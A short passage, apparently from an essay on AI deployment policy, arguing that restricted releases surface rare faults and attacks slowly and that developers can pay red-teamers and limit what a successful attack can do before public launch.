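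Restricting release reduces the harm from unknown failures, but it does so by reducing the use that would reveal them. OpenAI learned a good deal from the employees who used its long-running model in July. But if a fault appears once in a million conversations, 1,000 employees who each hold 20 conversations a day for a month would have only about a 45% chance of seeing it. A public service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

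A restricted release reveals less about attacks than about other failures, because employees and vetted experts have little reason to spend weeks trying to steal each other's data. The developer can learn much more by paying people to attack the system during this period, as Anthropic did with its filters. But attackers who want money or secrets may not try in earnest until the system is public, so before then the developer has to limit what a successful attack can do.
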